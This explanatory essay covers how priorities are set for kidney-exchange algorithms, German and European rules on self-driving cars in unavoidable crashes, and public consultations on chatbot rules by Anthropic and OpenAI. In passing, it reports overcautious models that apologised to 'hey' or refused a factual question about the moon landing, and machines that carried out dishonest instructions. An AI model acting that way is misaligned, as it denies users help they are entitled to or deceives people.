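Surgeries in a cycle are simultaneous so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. In a chain, each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If that donor backs out, the next patient loses a hoped-for transplant, but the next donor still has a kidney to trade. People can also decline to become donors at all, which is a form of ethical opt-out. Bonnefon and colleagues expect people's views of the priority rules to affect their willingness to donate. A donor who enters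 with a spouse has a strong reason to accept a rule they dislike, since leaving could deprive the spouse of a transplant, but an altruistic donor doesn't have that reason to stay.

Transplant centres can hold back their easy matches. Suppose centre A has two pairs that can trade with each other. One of them could instead join a three-way trade with two pairs from centre B, which have no other option. If A enters its pairs in the exchange, the algorithm picks the three-way trade, which helps one of A's patients and two of B's. If A arranges its own trade, it helps two of its patients and none of B's. The table shows each centre's average number of transplants per round, with A's listed first, if the centres take turns having the easy match.

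| | B enters its easy pairs | B holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters its easy pairs** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| **A holds them back** | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The centres therefore face a social dilemma, like the car buyers. The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often centres behave this way. Freedman and colleagues cite research on the problem, including work by the economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth on free riding in exchanges with many hospitals.

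Breaking ties by public preference gives centres no reason to enter their easy pairs. It could even discourage them, because a centre whose patient has a low score can expect that patient to lose ties. One remedy would be to give centres credit for entering easy pairs and to break later ties in their favour. But the exchange would then have to decide whether the credit or the public's preference comes first when they favour different patients.

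### Whom to ask

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to have a say. They also want whoever sets the priorities to have expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. Their online participants had no such advice.

The answer depends on which group is asked. In earlier studies reviewed in the interview paper, ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different allocation policies. Kidney specialists tended to put patients' health first and leave social questions to policymakers. Patients in Britain and transplant recipients in Australia thought both medical and personal traits were relevant, but disagreed about how to balance the benefit of a transplant against equal access.

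These groups know different things. Clinicians can say how long a kidney is likely to last, but their training doesn't teach them how much it should matter that a patient has children. The public has a better claim to decide that, since anyone might need a kidney and few people know what traits they will have when they do. Patients on the list understand the illness best, but a 70-year-old patient has a personal stake in how much age counts. Donors can say which rules would make them withdraw. That is a reason to consult them but not to let them set the priorities, because a rule isn't fair just because donors would withdraw without it.

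Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed wanted AI used cautiously in this field. Most of them wanted substantial human oversight, and several wanted a person to make the final decision. Nobody can check every possible set of trades in a large exchange, but people can set the priorities and review the trades the algorithm proposes. Surgeons already turn down some donor kidneys after a match.

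## German law on automated driving: a rule set by the state

Germany let a committee of experts choose a rule for self-driving cars, and parliament then made part of it law. The transport minister appointed the committee's 14 members, who began work in September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the committee. The other members included philosophers, lawyers and engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. They heard from outside experts and took test drives, but their account of the procedure doesn't mention a public survey.

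The report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

### What the commission could and could not agree on

Rule 7 gives human life priority over everything else, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission saw that the rule could go wrong, for example if a car avoided a person by hitting a road tanker and caused an oil spill. It kept the simple rule because cars can follow it with existing technology and it should prevent the most harm in most cases. When no person is at risk, the commission would protect highly developed animals before ordinary property.

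Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

The commission reconciles these two statements by looking at when the decision is made. Someone who programs a car in advance doesn't know who will be hit. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, it is even in the interest of those who are later sacrificed, as long as nobody can yet identify them. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can name beforehand. It contrasts such programming with a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The Constitutional Court rejected that law in 2006 because the state would have used identifiable,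 innocent passengers as a means of saving others.

In the worked example, where everyone spends the same time on foot, a casualty-minimising rule passes this test because it cuts everyone's risk from 10*p* to *p*. But someone who never walked would go from no risk to *p*. On real roads, some people walk much more than others, so hardly any program would reduce everyone's risk equally. Taken literally, the commission's condition would rule out most of the programs it seems to permit.

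The commission also refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thinks the answer may be different if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many can be saved, but its members could not agree on such cases and recommended further study.

The commission did not settle how to treat passengers either. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either hit them or go over the cliff. The commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others, so the car need not go over the cliff. But it also says that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The car therefore may not hit the children if they count as uninvolved, but the report gives no rule for choosing if they don't.

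In Rule 8, the commission acknowledges that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but that a court may later find she was not to blame. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such a judgment, which depends on the circumstances, into a general instruction written years before the crash.

### What parliament made law

The Bundesregierung (2021), Germany's federal government, proposed the legal rule in its bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. It applies to cars that drive without a driver in an approved area, which engineers call Level 4. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets these requirements:

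- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it considers their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

Parliament passed the law in May 2021, and it came into force that July. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, lists the rule as current law in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). The transport ministry added detailed approval procedures in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers last amended in May 2026.

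The statute's rule on accident avoidance leaves out the questions that had divided the commission, since it does not mention passengers, uninvolved people or the number of victims. The number of people in a car's path is not a personal characteristic, so a car that saves ten people rather than one seems compatible with the text, especially given the duty to reduce harm. A car that protects its passengers might also be compatible, since being a passenger is a position rather than a personal characteristic, though the duty to reduce harm counts against it. The text also doesn't make clear whether crossing on a red light is a personal characteristic. The German government said it preferred a general framework because a list of individual dilemmas would always have gaps.

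The bill also required a car in difficulty to stop in the way safest for other road users and third parties. It did not mention the car's occupants, but the law in force does. This provision is about stopping safely, not choosing between victims, but it shows how easily a rule can overlook one group.

German law lets a human supervisor outside the car switch it off or approve a manoeuvre, but requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. In the cheating experiments, by contrast, machines carried out dishonest instructions that many human agents refused.

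### Where the law and the public disagree

Awad and colleagues compared the commission's rules with people's answers on the Moral Machine. Rule 7 matches respondents' strong preference for sparing humans over animals. Rule 9 leaves open the option of saving the greater number, which respondents also strongly favoured. But Rule 9 also bans considering age, which conflicts with their preference for sparing the young.

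On other personal features, the law is closer to public opinion than the Moral Machine's results suggest. When Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it for sex, fitness and social status, so the main disagreement is about age.

The main argument for overriding the majority is that each person's life has equal worth, however many people would rather save someone else. The German government bases the rule on the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. These rights are meant to protect people whom a majority values less. If the government let a popular vote decide whether age makes one life count for more than another, it would have no principled reason to refuse a vote on other traits, such as disability.

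Supporters of an exception for children can reply that age differs from sex because everyone who grows old was young first. A rule favouring the young could therefore give each person the same protection over a lifetime, while a rule favouring women would never protect men. But people already 70 when a rule favouring the young took effect would be disadvantaged by it without ever having benefited. And if the young deserve priority because they have more years to live, then healthy people deserve priority over sick people, which rule 9 forbids.

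Kidney programmes give children extra points, so people do not always see a preference for the young as an insult to everyone else. However, if a patient dies after a kidney goes to a child instead of her, she dies of her disease, while a pensioner in the road may die because the car steered towards her. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save can accept a preference for the young in allocating kidneys and reject it for cars.

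The argument for following the majority is practical. When a car must hit either one child or one pensioner, one person dies either way, so ignoring age saves no extra lives. It could lead to more deaths if it put people off safer cars. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

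This argument needs evidence that people would refuse a car because it ignores age, and the Moral Machine didn't measure that. A car that favoured the young might also deter older buyers. It wouldn't prevent a backlash either, because the manufacturer would have to tell a pensioner's family that the car had hit her rather than someone younger because of her age. The experiments by De Freitas and Cikara suggest that people might find this more outrageous than a random choice.

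The government therefore has a good case for its rule, and can still respect the public's concern for children. German traffic rules already require drivers to take special care around children and older people. Slowing down near a playground allows for children running into the road. It doesn't rank anyone's life, and it may avoid the dilemma altogether.

### Should the owner choose?

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose in *The Ethical Knob* that users should set a knob to choose how their car behaves in an unavoidable crash. The settings would range from altruistic, which favours people outside the car, through impartial to egoistic, which favours the people inside. The manufacturer would only have to make sure the car followed the user's choice. The user, whose life is at stake, would be responsible for the decision, much as a human driver is today.

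The proposal addresses a concern that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also raised. A driver on the hillside can decide for herself whether to risk her life. If a programmer decides for her, even correctly, the decision is no longer hers. If the state tells the programmer what to do, it prescribes the "correct" ethical choice for everyone, which the commission called paternalistic.

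Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply in *Autonomous Cars* that letting owners choose their cars' settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner would choose the setting that protects her, and everyone would end up less safe. They conclude that a mandatory setting is in people's own interest, even if the car might sacrifice them.

The worked example supports them, since owners who choose freely all end up with a risk of 10*p* instead of *p*. A good default could reduce the damage, because many owners might never change the setting. Suppose cars left the factory on the impartial setting, which saves the greater number, and 20 per cent of owners switched to egoistic. Those who switched would be safer, with a risk of 2*p* compared with 3*p* for those who kept the default. Both risks are much lower than 10*p*, but everyone would still be worse off than under a mandatory rule.

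The objection that banning the egoistic setting is paternalistic is also weaker than it looks. A paternalistic rule restricts people for their own good, as a seat belt law does. This ban mainly protects pedestrians the car might hit, who have not agreed to the setting and can't see it.

The argument for a mandatory setting doesn't apply to someone who never walks, and it depends on people accepting the regulated car, which respondents in the 2015 surveys were reluctant to buy. It supports a mandatory rule only on the choice between the car's occupants and others, so it doesn't settle whether the rule should consider age.

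A compromise would let owners turn the knob only towards altruism. The law would set a minimum level of protection for people outside the car, and an owner could choose to take more risk on herself. This preserves her freedom to make choices that don't put others at greater risk, provided she rides alone. If her children are in the back, or a company owns the car, the person who sets the knob is not the only one who bears the risk.

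Manufacturers could also choose, and they do so by default if neither the owner nor the state does. They know what the technology can do, but they compete for the business of the people inside the car. Liability law may not give them a strong reason to protect pedestrians either. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the car owner's insurer in Germany normally pays the victim first. When insurers try to recover the money from the manufacturer, they often fail because software faults are hard to prove.

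German law lets the state decide how automated vehicles should behave, within the limits set by section 1e. The settings that the bill gives owners are for privacy and data processing. Owners can also decline to use a driverless car at all, because the commission opposed requiring people to use automated vehicles merely on the grounds that they are safer.

### Checking a rule that shows only in statistics

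When regulators banned bull bars, an inspector could see whether a car had one. Software can shift the same kind of risk without any visible part, so a regulator has to look for it in casualty statistics. Bonnefon and colleagues imagined two car models, one with a ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths of 1 to 2 and the other with a ratio of 1 to 7.

The ratio alone can mislead a regulator, as these invented models show.

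| Deaths per billion kilometres | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 to 2 |
| Model B | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Model C | 1.5 | 10.5 | 12 | 1 to 7 |

Model B is safer than model A for everybody, and its ratio is high only because it protects passengers so well. Model C has the same total as model A but shifts risk from passengers to pedestrians, much as a bull bar does. A regulator would therefore have to compare death rates for each group on similar journeys, because a car that drives mostly in cities meets more pedestrians than one that drives on motorways.

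Deaths are also too rare for a regulator to get a quick answer. It would need about 63 deaths for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a ratio of 1 to 2 from one of 1 to 7, using the usual 5 per cent standard for false alarms. In the invented country from earlier, ordinary crashes kill 20 people a year per million self-driving cars. At that rate, a model with a million cars on the road would take about three years to reach 63 deaths, and a fleet of 1,500 would have one death about every 33 years. Robotaxis drive further than private cars, but not nearly far enough to make this practical for a small fleet.

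Regulators can learn faster from injuries and near misses, which are more common. The German bill requires a car's owner to store data on accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves and interventions by the human supervisor. The data include the car's position, speed, acceleration and software version. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand them if it needs them to monitor safety. But the list does not expressly include the manoeuvres the car rejected or the risks it estimated for each person, which an investigator would need to work out why the car hit one person rather than another.

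Simulation is a better way to check compliance with the ban on personal characteristics. An auditor can simulate the same crash twice, once with a child and once with an adult of similar size and speed, and see whether the car steers differently. Thousands of such pairs would reveal even a small bias. This method works less well for the balance between passengers and pedestrians, because moving someone from the pavement to the passenger seat changes the physics of the crash. To check that balance, the auditor would have to examine how the program weighs expected injuries inside and outside the car.

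For now, German authorities rely partly on the manufacturers' word. A manufacturer must declare to the Authority, and in the vehicle's manual, that the car meets all the requirements of section 1e. Where officials cannot yet test a technical requirement, the federal government wanted this declaration to be enough for a transitional period. It also hoped the declaration in the manual would help people trust the cars. The Authority can withdraw an approval, and the withdrawal takes effect even while the manufacturer is challenging it, but officials can use this power only if they discover the violation.

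### Rules outside Germany

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an independent expert group advising the European Commission, argues that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be ethical if it follows from a fair distribution of risk in all its driving. The report sets no rule for whom to save in particular dilemmas. It suggests that cars might have to treat pedestrians and cyclists differently, for example by leaving them more room, to reduce inequalities in how much harm road users suffer. This approach suits the problem of the two ratios better than a rule about rare crashes, but the recommendations are not binding.

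EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, includes binding rules on dilemmas. Like the German statute, it forbids a car to weigh human lives by personal characteristics. It also forbids a car to put the protection of people outside it below the protection of those inside. A car that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others would break this rule, as would a car with an ethical knob set to egoistic. The German commission and parliament had both left open whether a car may favour its passengers. The regulation doesn't require a car to save the greater number, since a car could ignore numbers and still treat people inside and outside alike.

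The United Kingdom has chosen a general safety standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. Such a standard may not settle who should bear the remaining risk. Awad and colleagues give the example of two programs that both cut deaths from 100 to 20, where most of the dead are passengers under one program and cyclists under the other. Both programs could meet the standard unless the principles also addressed fairness between road users.

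UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain situations but can ask the driver to take over. Its standard for avoiding collisions is likewise a competent and careful human driver. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which governments planned to adopt in June 2026, relies on manufacturers to show that their systems are safe enough.

| Rule | Binding? | Personal characteristics | Passengers against others | Number of victims |
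|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Road Traffic Act | Yes | Must not count | Not settled | Not settled |
| European expert group, 2020 | No | No fixed rule for dilemmas | Fair distribution of risk | No fixed rule for dilemmas |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Must not count | People outside must not rank below those inside | Not settled |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Yes | General safety standard | General safety standard | General safety standard |
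| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | General safety standard | General safety standard | General safety standard |

None of these rules requires a car to minimise casualties at its passenger's expense. Respondents in 2015 admired that approach but didn't want it in their own cars.

### Has the German rule changed what people buy?

Germany passed its law before anyone could buy a car it applied to. On 27 April 2026, nearly five years later, the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. Cities were running trials, and Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen hoped to put robotaxis into service for business customers in 2026. So researchers have no sales figures to check for an ethical opt-out.

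Mercedes-Benz and BMW each offered German customers a Level 3 system for about €6,000 extra. In early 2026 both companies announced that they would drop it, citing high costs and weak demand. These decisions are little evidence about the ethics rule, because section 1e applies only to driverless cars. Buyers may have thought €6,000 too much for a system that worked on the motorway at up to 95 kilometres an hour (Mercedes-Benz) or 60 (BMW). Neither company has published how many it sold.

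The rule doesn't seem to be keeping driverless cars off German roads either. The studies and industry statements that the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages reviewed point mainly to the lack of common international rules and technical standards, a coordination problem that makes it hard for makers to sell the same vehicle abroad. The EU also still limited approval for Level 4 vehicles to small series of up to 1,500 a year.

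When driverless cars arrive, potential robotaxi customers may be better people to study than private buyers. The German government did not expect citizens to own such cars in the foreseeable future, and calculated the law's costs for commercial owners only. People will show whether they accept the rule by taking or avoiding robotaxis. A robotaxi company could separate the effect of the rule from that of price or convenience by telling a random half of its new customers how its cars treat passengers, pedestrians and children, and then comparing how often the two halves book a ride.

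## Public input into the rules of chatbots

The companies that build chatbots write the rules for most of what the chatbots say. Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have asked members of the public for input on those rules. Anthropic had about a thousand Americans propose principles and vote on them and then trained a model on the result. OpenAI had about a thousand people in 19 countries rank a chatbot's answers and compared their rankings with its own rules.

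### How a sentence becomes a rule for millions

A constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train an AI model. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, starts with a large set of prompts. For each prompt, a second model, the grader, picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A preference model learns from these pairwise comparisons and guides the chatbot's training, as the reward models described earlier do. People still supply the comparisons that teach the chatbot to be helpful.

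Everyone who uses a chatbot gets the same model, so rewording one of its written principles can change the answers that millions of people receive. In 2023, Anthropic's employees curated the constitution of its chatbot, Claude, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on their own experience with models. The company concedes in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its post on the public exercise, that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing values. Its partner in the exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project, runs public consultations on AI. The organisation explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose the constitutional method because people can read and understand written principles.

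Rules that the public votes for still need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must apply general language to cases that its writers did not foresee. Suppose the rules call for "respectful" answers and a student asks for a brutally honest review of a bad poem. The most respectful answer might soften the criticism, or it might do exactly what she asked. The grader settles such questions throughout training, without input from the people who voted for "respectful".

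### A thousand Americans propose and vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise in full. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The company did not track race, so it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The filter probably tilted the sample towards people interested in the subject. Huang and colleagues didn't expect much bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently read about and discussed generative AI.

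Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could write one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

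The Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three quarters of the statements, leaving 275. Most of its criteria were uncontroversial, such as excluding duplicates and hateful or unintelligible statements. It also removed statements it considered technically infeasible or about a product's features rather than values. For example, the researchers excluded one participant's statement that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution doesn't give a model the means to report anything. Anthropic acknowledges that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

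### How the score rewards broad support

Polis groups people who vote alike. It treats each person's votes as a position in a space with one dimension for every statement, then finds the two directions in which people differ most and uses them to draw a flat map of opinion. A clustering procedure places centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the middle of its group, repeating the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The procedure found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants.

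For each statement *s*, the researchers calculated a score called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = the product, over all groups *g*, of P(agree | *g*, *s*),

where P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* votes "agree" on the statement. With two groups, this is simply one agreement rate times the other. The table shows some invented cases against the cut-off the researchers ended up with, 0.723.

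| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Average of the two | Score | Enters the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 65% | 0.36 | No |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | No |
| 100% | 72% | 86% | 0.720 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Yes |

For the same average support across the two groups, equal support always scores higher than uneven support. Group size doesn't matter, so the smaller group could block any statement that fewer than 72 per cent of its members supported. This protects a minority better than averaging the weights of all voters does, but it doesn't help the minority get its own proposals accepted. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

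The protection covers only groups that the clustering finds. Suppose a religious minority makes up 5 per cent of each of the two groups and unanimously rejects a statement that 95 per cent of everyone else supports. About 90 per cent of each group agrees with the statement, so it passes easily with a score of 0.81.

The researchers set the cut-off only to match the size of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas in 58 principles. They took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, so that training would work as it had before. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so many statements only just made it or only just missed. The scores were also imprecise. If the votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement would have about 140, with about 50 of those from the smaller group. If 43 of those 50 people agreed, the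 true rate of agreement in their group could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 96 per cent. Chance could therefore easily have decided whether a statement near the cut-off was included.

### What the public agreed on, and what it left out

Huang and colleagues found that polarisation was low. They scored each statement by subtracting from 1 the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed with it. The median score was 0.25, which a statement would get if 85 per cent were in favour and 10 per cent against. The researchers suggest that public participation in AI development might transcend partisan divides.

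Much of this agreement may come from how general the statements were, since hardly anyone objects to a respectful AI. Huang and colleagues note that people may share a principle but disagree about how to apply it, and that they left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences, others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare, and neither statement passed. The public constitution therefore gives a chatbot no guidance on this conflict, though the chatbot still has to answer when someone asks about compulsory vaccination. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about training data in general. They argue that developers filter out examples on which people disagree, and so teach models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

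The researchers merged similar statements. For example, they combined three that condemned racism, sexism or discrimination into one principle. They did this partly because participants might repeat an idea without having seen that others had already proposed it, which would accidentally give it extra weight. But repetition can also show how much people care about an idea, and Anthropic, whose own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, says it is not sure the team made the right tradeoff. The researchers also rewrote each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became a principle to choose the most respectful response.

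About half of the concepts in the finished document overlap with Anthropic's. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity, answers that are easy to understand, and accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

### The two models compared

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. Both were about the size of Claude Instant, a smaller model in Anthropic's range. Early versions were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, and the team had to give harmlessness less weight. The table gives the main results.

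| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ), nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The bias test uses questions that don't contain enough information for an answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Disability was among the areas that improved most, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic describes the difference as clear but small, and says it was the only clear difference in its evaluations.

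People who chatted with the models saw little difference either. The models were rated for helpfulness the way chess players are rated for skill, and the gap between them was well within the margin of error. Their harmlessness ratings differed by 22 points, which Huang and colleagues call only just significant. The paper's text and table show different models ahead, because the score is labelled harmlessness in one and harmfulness in the other. A 22-point lead for either model means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons.

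Public input did not noticeably shift the model's politics. On questions from American opinion surveys, both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives. The public model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. It was more forthcoming on questions with a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

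None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution. When the researchers showed the public model one of the public's principles, it tended to agree, but a model can endorse a principle and still break it. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. The training may not have covered some principles at all. The researchers used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake, because a principle about disability has little effect if few of the prompts involve disability.

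### OpenAI asks people to judge answers

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. It first sought outside help through a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which funded ten teams to test ways of involving the public. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that it had since run its own pilot studies, in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

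OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes another exercise with about 1,000 participants. They lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the rules. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

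The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If it refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would reach 50 per cent. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which likely influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Running the same model without the Spec would have shown how much.

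OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one method, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against people's written explanations. The researcher noticed things the automatic method missed, for example, that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the second method would not work with a million participants, because no researcher could read all their responses.

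OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, including whether a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale. OpenAI mentions targeted political persuasion as one such risk. It also notes that participants could judge erotica without considering children's safety. The company did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

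The two companies also asked different questions. Anthropic invited people to help pick rules for a chatbot, which resembles a vote on a law. OpenAI asked people to rank particular answers by their own preference. Someone may well prefer an answer that helps her write a persuasive message to her neighbours, but not want every campaign in the country to have the same help in writing to her. The reviewers at OpenAI had good reason to consider that difference, but they could also have asked the participants what help the chatbot should give everyone.

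### Advice without binding force

OpenAI's staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of the spec. The public can comment through feedback forms and published criticism or take part in exercises like the one in 2025, but the company is not obliged to act on what people say.

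Bachmann and colleagues observe that in the wider industry, too, a small number of decision-makers typically make the important design choices. Developers of blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, have experimented with spreading such decisions over many participants. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) finds that this kind of governance has yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

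A sceptic could conclude that these exercises have had little lasting effect. In Anthropic's, for example, the public had considerable power over the constitution because a formula turned votes into principles, but the constitution governed only a research model. OpenAI's exercise led to changes in the rules for its actual products, but staff chose which changes to make. Neither company has given the public considerable power over the rules for its actual products.

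Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models in 2024 and credited the public exercise for it. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, although that feedback includes criticism from users and experts as well as organised consultation. Both companies released their data, so outsiders can check the analysis. On this evidence, the exercises have had a modest influence on the details of the rules and very little influence on who decides them.

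There are reasonable arguments against making the results binding. A thousand people who spend an hour on a survey have not thought about how a rule might be abused, and organised groups would have more reason to answer strategically if the result were final. But a company's staff also have commercial interests, and may reject a rule as impractical when it is only expensive. A developer could keep the right to reject proposals but promise in advance to publish every one that reaches a certain level of support, along with its decision and the reasons.

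Outsiders would also need to know whether the models follow the adopted rules. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the document as possible, and reported that newer models comply better than older ones. It attributes a small part of the improvement to judging the older models by rules written after their release.

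### Letting an agent speak for you

A thousand participants is a small number for a product with millions of users, and consultations that include real discussion are even smaller. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while a separate agent drafts the policy.

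The researchers first tried this with simulated people, who discussed rules for swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the simulated people were so easily satisfied with general statements. The researchers therefore made them choose by dividing a budget among four safety priorities, and real disagreement appeared. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but the result is still a reason to be careful with the consensus Anthropic found, since its participants also voted on general statements and never had to give up one principle for another.

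In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of making such a budget. They joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, sent an agent to speak for them, or told a single AI model what they thought and let it write the policy.

| Process | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Being represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| Giving input to a single AI | 6.1 |

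The main finding is that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that people filled in after each process. It falls to about 58 per cent when calculated from the direct comparison at the end of the study, and to 40 per cent when calculated from ratings during the discussions. Each person in the direct discussion was the only human taking part. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, opinion was evenly split.

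Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, object to delegating a citizen's part in a debate to an agent. They argue that people gain understanding and change their minds only if they take part, so they want AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions among people. The experiment slightly supports this argument. People's own budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average after a direct discussion and by 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is statistically significant but small, and people represented by an agent still changed their minds quite a lot.

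Unequal influence may be a bigger problem. In nearly 6,000 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people, agents moved the budget closer to their person's wishes when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Telling them to exaggerate those numbers worked less well than having them state the numbers plainly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. A public consultation would therefore have to give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, or people who know how to instruct an agent would have more say than those who don't.

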